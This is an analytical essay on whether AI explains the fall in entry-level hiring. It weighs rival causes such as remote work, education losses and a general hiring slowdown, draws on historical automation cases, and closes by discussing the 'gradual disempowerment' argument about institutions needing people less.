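Lambert and Schindler think that researchers have mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. A junior working from home is harder to supervise, and learns less from colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, describe this with a model in which an employer values a junior both for current work and for the chance of gaining a senior. In simplified form:

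*value of a junior = (output − cost of supervision − wage + p × value of a senior) ÷ (r + p + q)*

Here *p* is the share of juniors who become seniors each year, *q* is the share who leave and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future gains. Suppose a junior produces $70,000 of work a year, earns $50,000 and takes up 10% of the time of a senior whose time is worth $150,000. The firm gains $5,000 a year from the junior. If a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm after pay, and *p* is 20%, *q* is 15% and *r* is 5%, then the junior is worth $62,500.

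Now suppose that remote work raises supervision to 12% of the senior's time and lowers *p* to 15%. The junior's value falls to about $48,600, although their output and wage are the same. The firm then has a reason to hire more experienced people instead.

Remote work and AI affect mostly the same jobs. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that measures only one of the two could therefore wrongly attribute the other's effects to it.

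To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They estimated how the junior share of new hires changed in jobs with more exposure to either one. When they tested each alone, the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points more for each standard deviation of remote-work exposure, and by 1.6 points more for each standard deviation of AI exposure. When they tested both together, the remote-work figure fell only to 1.6 points, but the AI figure fell to 0.45. In most of their joint estimates, the effect of AI was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

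Lambert and Schindler also looked at which firms had offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. In 2023–2025, these firms shifted away from junior recruitment by about 0.7 to 1.2 points more than firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. Data on remote-work offers is better evidence than an exposure score because it reflects what employers did. They had no equivalent data on which firms had adopted AI.

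Remote work may come out ahead in the joint test partly because it is better measured. Lambert and Schindler's main remote-work score comes from real job advertisements, while their main AI score estimates what a language model could do in theory. When two causes overlap, the better-measured one tends to appear more important. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that only implausibly large ones could produce their result, but the score could still be systematically wrong. Remote work also came out ahead when they used a score based on actual use of Claude, which supports their result. In Britain, however, both causes remained significant in one of the tests.

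The timing also does not fit neatly with Lambert and Schindler's explanation, because remote work spread in 2020 but the junior share of hires fell most clearly from late 2022. They suggest that firms adjusted their hiring only once emergency remote-work arrangements had become permanent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to their payroll records as closely as they could, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job titles and work histories from online profiles, so the two groups may be counting different people. In the payroll records, the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears among jobs that people cannot do from home. Remote work is unlikely to explain much of the decline in exposed jobs of this kind, such as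 bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks.

Lambert and Schindler's results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring. If AI led firms to hire fewer people at every level, that balance might not change. They accept that AI could have large effects that their study would not detect.

The unemployment rate of recent American graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent increase among young graduates. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Young and unemployed?* reports that young graduates now have a notably higher unemployment rate than older ones in occupations suited to remote work, with little gap in other occupations. The 64% applies to the rise in graduates' unemployment,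 not to the payroll gap, which is a difference in employment between occupations.

### Education: a rival cause or a sign of AI

Controlling for education reduces the payroll gap more than any other control, but the result is hard to interpret. Education could be a confounder, a factor linked to AI exposure that harms young workers for a different reason. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between about 15 and 19 when schools and colleges closed in 2020. If they learned less, employers may be less willing to hire them for work that depends on academic skills. That would affect young workers but not their older colleagues, which matches the payroll data. The gap would also widen as more of the affected students reached working age, so its growth since 2022 is consistent with this explanation.

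Education could also be part of how AI affects employment. If AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, its effect will be largest in graduate occupations. The exposure score β is an imperfect measure of what AI can do, and an occupation's share of graduates may capture some of what β doesn't measure. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this control as a range of about 9 to 18 points. The higher figure is better if the share of graduates mainly indicates how much of the work AI can do, and the lower one if something else hurt graduates. The estimates are so uncertain partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare.

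Separating graduate from non-graduate occupations helps a little in distinguishing AI from other causes. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the occupations least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed, which a decline in the quality of graduates would not easily explain. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and differed much less by exposure. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs in general, or AI may affect nearly all of them and the exposure score may distinguish poorly between them.

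### A general slowdown in hiring

A general slowdown in hiring could also have hit young workers hardest without any employer deciding to replace them. LinkedIn data that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite show that in July 2025 entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and all hiring was 18% below, so most of the entry-level decline matched a decline in hiring overall. During a slowdown, people with jobs become less willing to resign, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

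Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that grouping workers by age makes the effect look larger. In a year without hiring or dismissals, the group aged 22 to 25 can shrink by a quarter as people turn 26, while older groups stay about the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

A general hiring slowdown could reduce youth employment more in AI-exposed jobs even if AI played no part, because those jobs more often require a degree and so have fewer workers under 22. Suppose that a graduate occupation and a shop job each have 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, with 250 at each age, and that both stop hiring for a year. In each, 250 workers turn 26 and leave the age group. The graduate occupation has no younger staff to replace them, so it falls to 750. The shop also employs 250 people aged 21, who turn 22 that year, so it still has 1,000.

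Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, for whom exposed and less exposed jobs depend on new recruits to a more similar extent. The figures for this younger group are more volatile because the sample is smaller. They also find that firms reduced hiring of exposed young workers below the rate needed to replace those who left or aged out of the group, but did not do so for other workers.

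A general slowdown therefore probably explains some of the gap but, given these comparisons, is unlikely to explain all of it. A slowdown and AI could also act together, because an employer under pressure to save money may find it easier to leave a post empty if software can do some of the work.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

Most of these arguments rely on exposure scores. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead uses surveys from late 2023 and late 2024 that asked Danish workers whether they and their employers used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs, which Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, can match to surveys it sends to every resident's digital mailbox. About 25,000 people responded to each survey, from 11 highly exposed occupations that included software developers, lawyers, office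 clerks and teachers.

Humlum and Vestergaard counted a workplace as an adopter if workers said their employer encouraged the use of AI chatbots. By late 2024, 43% of workplaces were adopters, and only about 6% banned chatbots. Workers may not know their employer's policy, but colleagues usually gave similar answers. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes at adopters with those at other workplaces from November 2022 to December 2024.

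As in the United States, employment of early-career workers had declined in several occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Total hours worked also changed no differently at these workplaces than at others, and the estimates rule out an effect of more than 2%. There was also no effect on hiring, departures or earnings, even where employers supplied both a company chatbot and training.

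The Danish estimates are precise enough to rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in early-career workers' share of staff, which was about 8%. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9% fall in junior employment at American adopters. A fall of that size would lower an 8% share by about 0.7 points if total staff stayed the same. The Danish data therefore exclude such an effect at these workplaces, though their definition of early-career workers differs from the American study's definition of juniors.

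Humlum and Vestergaard also calculated how much of the national decline AI adoption could explain. If every adopting workplace had experienced the largest fall consistent with their data, the national early-career share would have dropped by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. It actually dropped by about 0.6 points. They call AI's possible contribution small, although this upper limit is almost a quarter of the decline.

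Chatbot users' work changed even though there was no effect on employment. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks such as checking AI output. They were also more likely to have changed occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that employers reorganised work before changing how many people they employed.

Humlum and Vestergaard's method can only detect differences between AI adopters and other workplaces. If both groups stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work, the comparison would show no effect. They mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the national decline. The two groups also differed less in AI use than this division implies, because about 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work even at workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training.

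### Why Denmark and the United States might differ

The most obvious difference is the period covered. The Danish records end in December 2024, and in the American same-firm estimates the gap appears to have become noticeable only that year. Most of the Danish data may therefore be too early to show an effect. The American gap has widened since, and AI has become much better at doing whole tasks with little supervision.

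The studies also define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build AI into its work, while in the Danish study an employer only had to encourage staff to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard question whether job advertisements reliably show who uses AI, but a firm that hires a specialist is probably planning larger changes than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT. Both results could be right if AI reduces junior hiring only at firms that redesign their work around it.

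Employment law is a less convincing explanation. Hiring and dismissing people is relatively cheap in both Denmark and the United States, and workers in the two countries had taken up AI at similar rates. Public employment and collective agreements may matter for some groups, such as teachers. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, including software development and marketing, where employers have more freedom. Their estimates for single occupations are imprecise, though, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

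### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful new evidence would be records of each employer's AI use, linked to the age, occupation and start date of every employee. The American payroll data cover employees but not AI use, and researchers cannot match the data to other sources because ADP removes the firms' identities. Researchers can already link the two in Denmark, so another survey there, with records through 2026, could show whether the effect was absent or only delayed.

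Separating the effects of AI from those of remote work would require data on firms that adopted one without the other. Junior hiring should have fallen at firms that use AI heavily but kept everyone in the office if AI is the cause, and at remote firms that make little use of AI if remote work is. Lambert and Schindler also call for such data.

To test whether education is a cause, researchers would need to compare applicants with similar measured skills who left school before and after the pandemic. Interest rates and the general slowdown are easier to test over time, because if they are the main causes, young people's employment in exposed occupations should recover when hiring does.

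Even good records of adoption would not show whether AI caused a change in hiring, because firms choose whether to use it. A struggling firm may adopt AI to cut costs when it would have hired fewer juniors anyway, while a growing firm may adopt it and hire more. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment that offered Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to randomly chosen workers, which avoids this problem when studying how individuals work. To study hiring, researchers would have to randomise access between whole firms or departments and follow their recruitment for several years. They would also need to ask about posts that managers considered and never opened, because a firm may cut hiring in expectation of AI before it starts using any.

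## The view that reduced hiring is a mild form of adjustment

Even if AI has caused much of the fall in junior hiring, this may be one of the less harmful ways for a technology to reduce employment. When an occupation shrinks because employers recruit fewer people, those already working in it keep their jobs. The young people they turn away have not yet spent years learning the work, so they can train for something else or apply to employers who are still recruiting. On this view, reduced hiring gradually moves labour from shrinking occupations to growing ones without making anyone start a new career at 50.

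The argument depends on the occupation shrinking no faster than people leave it, since employers would otherwise have to dismiss staff as well. It also depends on people who would have entered the occupation finding work elsewhere at similar pay. Economists have tested both assumptions on earlier technologies, with mixed results.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 most local telephone calls in the United States went through an operator, who connected the two lines by hand. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network so that callers could dial numbers themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

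Most operators were young, white, American-born women, and about 4% of working women in that group did the job. The companies switched over one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changeovers from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities that had switched with cities that had not. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched.

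After a changeover, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%. This eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young women in the group, but many more women lost the chance of a first job, because up to 40% of operators left each year and each post provided a first job to several women in turn. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the largest cohorts may have lost this chance.

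Even so, young women were about as likely to be in work after a changeover as before. The table shows how their jobs changed, in percentage points of all working women in the group.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Shop assistant | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.1 | +0.1 |
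| Office machine operator | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Other office clerk | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Secretarial work paid about as well as telephone work, but restaurant work paid less. Women in their early twenties therefore lost little, while those aged 16 to 20 ended up in occupations that paid about 2% less on average. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of doctors hiring stenographers to take patient notes. They think employers found new uses for workers the telephone companies no longer wanted.

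This result is less certain than it sounds. The operator jobs that disappeared were equal to about 0.7% of all young women in the group, working or not. The estimated change in the share who worked was almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9. A fall of 0.7 points, which would mean that no other work replaced the lost jobs, is just inside this interval. The wage data are also thin, and are consistent with a change of 10% in either direction.

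The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 operators to the next census, using family trees that descendants had posted on the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow women who changed their names when they married. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 at the start were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less than those they would otherwise have had.

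The operators are therefore a partial counterexample to the mild view. Newcomers adapted, as that view predicts, but employers did not spare the incumbents. This strengthens the case for attrition in one respect, because it suggests that people who have invested in an occupation have more to lose than people who have not yet entered it.

The telephone companies did not rely on attrition because they needed operators to connect calls until the day of the changeover. At 40% annual turnover, an exchange that stopped hiring would have lost 64% of its operators in two years. The changeover itself took only a few minutes and left most operators with nothing to do. AI tools that take over office work task by task give employers more time to reduce staff through attrition. A company that switched its whole call centre to software on a single date would be in much the same position as the telephone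 companies.

### Industrial robots in Germany

German manufacturing is a better example of employers cutting recruitment first. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used social security records to follow employment in 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014. They had no count of robots by region, so they estimated it from each region's industries. If carmakers nationally installed many robots per worker, a region with many car workers got a high estimate. They also used robot adoption in other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase in robots that came from better technology rather than from events in Germany.

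On average, each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs and increased employment elsewhere by about 2.0, mostly in firms that provide services to other businesses. Total employment barely changed.

Dauth and colleagues then broke down the loss in manufacturing employment by where people had been in 1994. The figures are the percentage change in manufacturing employment for each additional robot per thousand workers.

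| Manufacturing workers in 2014, by their position in 1994 | Effect of robots (%) |
|---|---|
| In manufacturing, at the same plant | +0.17 |
| In manufacturing, at a different plant | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| In another sector in the region | −0.05 |
| In another region | 0.00 |
| Not employed | −0.09 |
| All | −0.47 |

Robots made incumbents more likely to stay at their original plant, usually in a different occupation. Incumbents who left found it harder to get another manufacturing job, but incumbents account for only about a sixth of the lost manufacturing jobs. More than half of the loss came from young people who never entered manufacturing. Young people also account for most of the new jobs in services, so as a group they appear to have gained at least as many jobs as they lost.

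Young people also changed what they studied. In regions with more robots, a larger share of workers under 30 had university degrees and a smaller share had apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have been better off in the long run.

These estimates are imprecise. Dauth and colleagues report two sets of standard errors, and under the stricter set, neither young entrants' loss of manufacturing jobs nor their gain in service jobs is statistically significant at the 5% level.

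Some incumbent workers also lost earnings. Average earnings over the twenty years hardly changed, but only because gains for people who stayed at their plant offset losses for people who had to leave. Machine operators did worst. Over the period, those in an industry with heavy robot use (at the 75th percentile) earned less in total, by about 41% of a year's pay, than those in an industry with light use (at the 25th).

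German institutions may have helped. In regions where more workers belonged to unions, the effect of robots on keeping incumbents at their plants was twice as large. The fall in young entrants was also smaller there, so this protection does not seem to have come at the expense of newcomers, though again the estimates are imprecise.

The gains in services were not inevitable either. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose method Dauth and colleagues adopted, found that robots reduced both employment and wages in American local labour markets, so other work there did not grow enough to replace the jobs lost to robots. The German result supports the view that reduced hiring is a mild adjustment only where other local employment is growing.

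### The decline of routine jobs

Computers affected a much wider range of work than either robots or telephone switches did. They affected what economists call routine work, meaning tasks that people can do by following set procedures, such as operating a machine or processing invoices. The share of American adults with a routine job fell from more than one in three in the late 1980s to about one in four by 2014.

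Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, investigated whether this happened because fewer people entered routine jobs or because more people left them. They used the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households in consecutive months, to calculate how often people moved between routine jobs, other jobs, unemployment and being outside the labour force from 1976 to 2012. Their calculation has the form:

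*number in each group next month = monthly rates of movement between groups × number in each group this month*

They could then return one rate to its level before the decline began, leave the others as they were, and see how many routine jobs would have survived. Routine employment fell from about 36% of the population at its peak to 27% at the end of 2012. If unemployed people had continued to find routine jobs at the old rate, the share would have fallen only to about 30%. Reduced hiring of unemployed people accounts for 37% of the decline, but only 17% of the decline up to 2007.

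Two other changes also mattered: fewer people entered routine jobs from outside the labour force, and more routine workers left the labour force altogether. All three together explain nearly two-thirds of the decline. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers write that changes in how often people resigned or lost their jobs explain very little. The fall in entry among people aged 16 to 34 was the most important change for any group. Christopher Smith, an economist at the Federal Reserve, also found that fewer young people were entering these jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *A polarized future for our labor market?*

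Reduced hiring affects experienced workers as well as newcomers, because those who lose their jobs have more trouble getting back in. About half of the effect of reduced hiring from unemployment came from people who had previously worked in routine jobs. Among unemployed people from routine manual jobs, the rate of return to such work fell from 23% in the late 1970s to 14% in 2009–2012.

Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all the loss of routine jobs happened during economic downturns, rather than gradually. The two findings are compatible if employers dismissed routine workers in recessions, as they always had, but then did not hire replacements in the recovery. Incumbents could then lose their occupation without any rise in the rate of dismissal. AI could have a similar effect if employers who are now leaving junior posts empty dismiss experienced people in the next recession and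 find that they no longer need to replace them.

Not everyone moved to a better job. Unemployed clerical and administrative workers, many of them women with more education, increasingly moved up into professional and managerial jobs. Blue-collar workers more often moved into other routine jobs or low-paid services. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the groups that left routine work also account for much of the increase in low-wage manual jobs and in the number of people without work. But in their model, automation alone explains only a fairly small part of these changes.

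### Why shrinking occupations grow older

If occupations shrink mainly through reduced hiring, the average age of their workers should rise. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, with 25 at each age from 22 to 61, and everyone retires at 62. If employers hire nobody for five years, 875 workers remain and their average age rises from 41.5 to 44.

David Autor and David Dorn tested this idea in a 2009 paper, *This Job Is "Getting Old"*. They reasoned that occupations usually grow by hiring young people and shrink by hiring fewer of them, and they found that workers in shrinking occupations in the United States did get older relative to those in growing ones. They then looked at places that had specialised in middle-skill work in 1980. Over the next 25 years, people there did find other work, as the mild view holds, but for those without a college education it was mostly worse work. They lost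 middle-skill jobs and gained almost as many low-skill ones, while college-educated workers moved into both higher- and lower-skill jobs.

The telephone operator workforce also aged, even though many existing operators lost their jobs. Young, white, American-born women made up 59% of operators in the telephone industry in 1930 and 28% in 1940. Telephone companies employed about 65,000 fewer of these women and about 36,000 more operators from other groups. Machines had taken over the simple local calls, leaving long-distance and emergency calls, which required experience. An ageing workforce is therefore weak evidence that employers have spared incumbents, because it does not show what happened to the older workers who left.

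The American payroll records show that occupations exposed to AI are also losing young workers and gaining older ones, but total employment in the most exposed of them has grown. In Autor and Dorn's account, occupations age because they are shrinking. These are aging while they grow, so a shortage of work cannot fully explain why employers are hiring fewer beginners. Employers seem to want a different mix of workers.

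### When AI leads to more junior hiring

AI does not necessarily reduce entry-level hiring everywhere. Baird and colleagues (2026), cited by Meng and Chen, linked firms' adoption of the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. If adoption caused the extra hiring, AI itself could create some of the growing demand that the mild view relies on.

This could happen because cheaper software makes it worthwhile to produce more of it. Suppose AI makes junior programmers 25% more productive. A firm then needs 20% fewer junior hours for the same output. But if its output rises by more than 25%, it needs more junior hours than before. Firms with a long list of software they could never afford to build might well expand by that much. A payroll department has less reason to expand, since it will not issue more payslips just because each one costs less.

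Two differences may explain why the finding seems to conflict with the fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at AI adopters. A firm can give Copilot to its programmers without changing who does what, whereas the adopters in their study were recruiting specialists to build AI into their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger also counted juniors in all occupations, so firms could hire more junior programmers and still employ fewer juniors overall.

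The association may also arise because fast-growing software firms are likely to buy new tools and hire more programmers at the same time, even if the tools have no effect on hiring. Nationally, employment of young software engineers has fallen since late 2022. If Copilot did increase hiring at the firms that adopted it, either the increase was too small to make up for losses elsewhere, or those firms drew junior engineers away from other firms.

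### Lasting losses from a poor start

A strong objection to this view is that missing a first job can lower a person's pay for many years. Most of the evidence comes from people who graduated in recessions. In a 2010 paper, Lisa Kahn studied white American men who left college between 1979 and 1989. She found that each additional percentage point of unemployment at graduation reduced starting wages by 6% to 7%, and that wages were still about 2.5% lower fifteen years later.

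In 2012, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found smaller losses among Canadian men. Graduating in a typical recession, defined as a five-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate, reduced earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. Graduates started at worse-paying firms and recovered by moving to better ones. Those from less advantaged courses and colleges moved more slowly, and some never caught up.

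Those who consider reduced hiring mild can accept all this and reply that dismissal is worse. In the earlier example of a firm of 1,000 people, the employer could reach 940 either by dismissing 60 people or by hiring 90 instead of 150. Either way, it would have about 141 vacancies to fill in each later year, so the choice is between 60 people losing their jobs and 60 people not being hired.

On the available figures, a missed start costs a worker less than the loss of an established job. If the Canadian loss shrinks steadily from 9% to nothing over ten years, it adds up to about 45% of a year's pay. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost about 25% of their earnings a year, and that the loss persisted six years later. Over six years, losses at that rate add up to one and a half years'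 pay.

This comparison makes attrition look somewhat less harmful than it is. The Canadian figure is an average for everyone who graduated in a recession, including people who got the job they wanted, so those who didn't probably lost more. The Pennsylvania workers had been with their employers for at least six years, and an employer that dismisses its most recent recruits would do less damage. Even if a missed start cost a worker twice the Canadian figure, it would still cost less than being dismissed after long service.

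Losses from a recession may not be a good guide to losses from AI. Graduates might do better this time, because a recession reduces hiring almost everywhere, while AI leaves many occupations unaffected. The payroll records also show no clear fall in starting pay for young people who do get jobs in exposed occupations. But recessions end, and the Canadian graduates recovered because better firms eventually had vacancies for people with a few years' experience. If employers permanently reduce junior hiring, young people may never get the experience that those vacancies require.

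### Whether AI will reach the alternatives

The mild view also depends on newcomers being able to find other work. A telephone switch could connect calls but not type a letter, so a woman who lost the chance to be an operator could become a secretary. AI can do part of the work in both jobs. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 19% of American workers are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed to AI, whereas operators made up about 2% of working women in 1920. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone automation directly affected a smaller share of jobs than AI may.

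They also give reasons why AI might be easier to absorb. Mechanical switching only replaced labour, while AI also helps people do their work. Operators also lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers are likely to today. Finally, people who look only at existing occupations will tend to underestimate how much other work there will be. Nobody in 1920, for example, could have listed all the industries that would soon employ secretaries.

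Whether this happens again depends on whether people or machines do the new work. Feigenbaum and Gross draw on a theory by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which automation makes labour cheaper and more plentiful, so firms invent new tasks for it. This requires people to have an advantage over machines in those tasks. They easily had one over telephone switches, but are less likely to have one over a technology that can learn many kinds of office work, since employers may give the new tasks to AI as soon as they think of them. New jobs would then survive mainly where customers want a person, where the law requires one, or where the work is physical and AI is still bad at it.

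So far, young Americans seem to be finding other work. In the payroll records, growth in the less exposed occupations has made up for roughly two-thirds of the jobs that people aged 22 to 25 lost in the more exposed ones. The records cannot show whether the same people moved or whether they would have preferred the jobs that disappeared, so a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but now manages a shop counts as having adjusted successfully.

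South Korea has had much less success. Youth employment there also fell slightly outside the highly exposed industries. The shrinking youth population explains part of this decline, but other industries clearly did not take in the young people who could not find work in the highly exposed ones.

General economic conditions may matter as much as AI's abilities. In the American cities that suffered most at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after telephone companies installed mechanical switches. Employers with too few customers had little reason to find new uses for labour. Hiring in the United States is already weak, and a recession would weaken it further, so this is a poor time to rely on other employers to hire the people AI displaces.

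Education is also a less reliable way out than it was for young Germans, who could respond to robots by going to university instead of taking an apprenticeship. AI affects much of the work that graduates do, and in Korea young graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than less educated young people. Some young people could train as electricians or nurses instead, but they have to choose years before they look for a job. Most Americans who finished a four-year degree in the spring of 2026 started it in the autumn of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

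## The view that reduced hiring is a step towards human disempowerment

Some AI researchers worry that as employers and governments come to need people less, they may have less reason to serve them. This could happen even if everyone had enough money. The mild view instead judges unfilled vacancies by what happens to the people who would have filled them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. The process it describes requires only that firms, governments and consumers keep choosing machines over people when machines are cheaper or better. It could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power.

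### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why the economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions depend on people's labour and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than votes but is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

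In their example, shops stock coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because they work. If machines did the work, those customers would stop earning wages and lose their influence as buyers. They would also lose bargaining power as workers, because a strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs.

Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made European states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders.

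But an institution can need people's work and still treat them terribly, as slave owners did. Being needed gives workers influence only if they can withhold their work, so the argument applies best to societies where workers are already fairly free.

### Competition and lost investment in skills

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions towards AI even if the people running them have doubts. A firm whose managers check every decision an AI makes will be slower than a rival that lets the AI decide, and may have to copy the rival or lose customers. AI also costs less, because training an accountant takes years, while running another copy of a model takes only computing power. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people, and few comparable rules apply to AI.

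The part of the argument most relevant to entry-level hiring is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, even before it can do the work. If an accountancy firm expects AI to do most audits in four years, and a trainee takes four years to become a good auditor, the firm has little reason to hire the trainee. Four years later it has fewer auditors, so it needs the AI more, even if the AI is worse than expected.

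Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior recruitment because of what they expected AI to do. This would be an example, though the researchers could not test it. The cycle could also reverse. If the AI performed worse than expected, auditors would be scarce, their pay would rise, and training them would be worthwhile again. The cycle therefore can't last long unless AI becomes good enough to justify the expectations.

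### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose economic influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP. If the economy grew fivefold while consumer spending only doubled, people could buy twice as much, but their spending would fall to 28% of GDP. Firms would then have more reason to serve other buyers, such as companies building data centres for AI.

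Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looked rich. Businesses run by AI might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop producing things that only people want. The employment data show nothing like this, and at most could show an early stage of relative disempowerment.

### How losses spread to the state and culture

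Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a natural resource such as oil. Such a government does not need to tax its citizens much, so it needs their consent less. It can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison. They also quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour:

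*maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))*

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives half of all income, the maximum is 40% of GDP. If capital receives 90%, the maximum is below 10%, and most governments would have to find another source of money.

Real rentier states fit the comparison only partly. Irwin and colleagues are wrong that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil income, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still needs its people to work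 and pay taxes, so its experience does not show what would happen if their labour were worth little.

In this account, culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems produced and spread most content, a harmful idea could persist without a healthy community to support it.

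Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence over the economy, their influence over culture and government becomes harder to protect. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to make up for lost wages can also weaken people's political influence. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

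Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax the use of AI models before losing the incentive to look after their citizens. But if the rentier comparison is right, relying on the revenue would itself weaken that incentive.

### How unfilled vacancies fit the argument

Kulveit and colleagues write about AI replacing people in general. Applying their argument to unfilled vacancies requires seven premises, three of which are inferred from the evidence on hiring.

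1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. (Stated by Kulveit and colleagues.)
2. Competition leads employers to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better. (Stated.)
3. Employers invest less in human skills once they expect AI to take over the work. (Stated.)
4. Much of this replacement happens through posts that lapse, without a decision that anyone has to defend in public. (Inference.)
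5. Few of the people who lose out can show that they were harmed. (Inference.)
6. Reliance on human work therefore falls before resistance forms. (Inference. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people would resist in time, but mainly because pressure in one area spreads to the others.)
7. Once institutions rely less on people, they serve them less well, and people have less power to object. (Stated.)

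Anthropic's interviews are fairly good evidence that unfilled jobs disappear without much notice. Managers still make a decision when they cut a recruitment budget, but they seldom have to defend it in public.

Individuals can rarely prove a loss. A graduate whose application fails cannot tell whether the firm would once have hired two more people, and unfair dismissal law does not protect someone the firm never employed. But people can still notice a loss as a group. Even without a payroll study, young Koreans can see that their friends are out of work.

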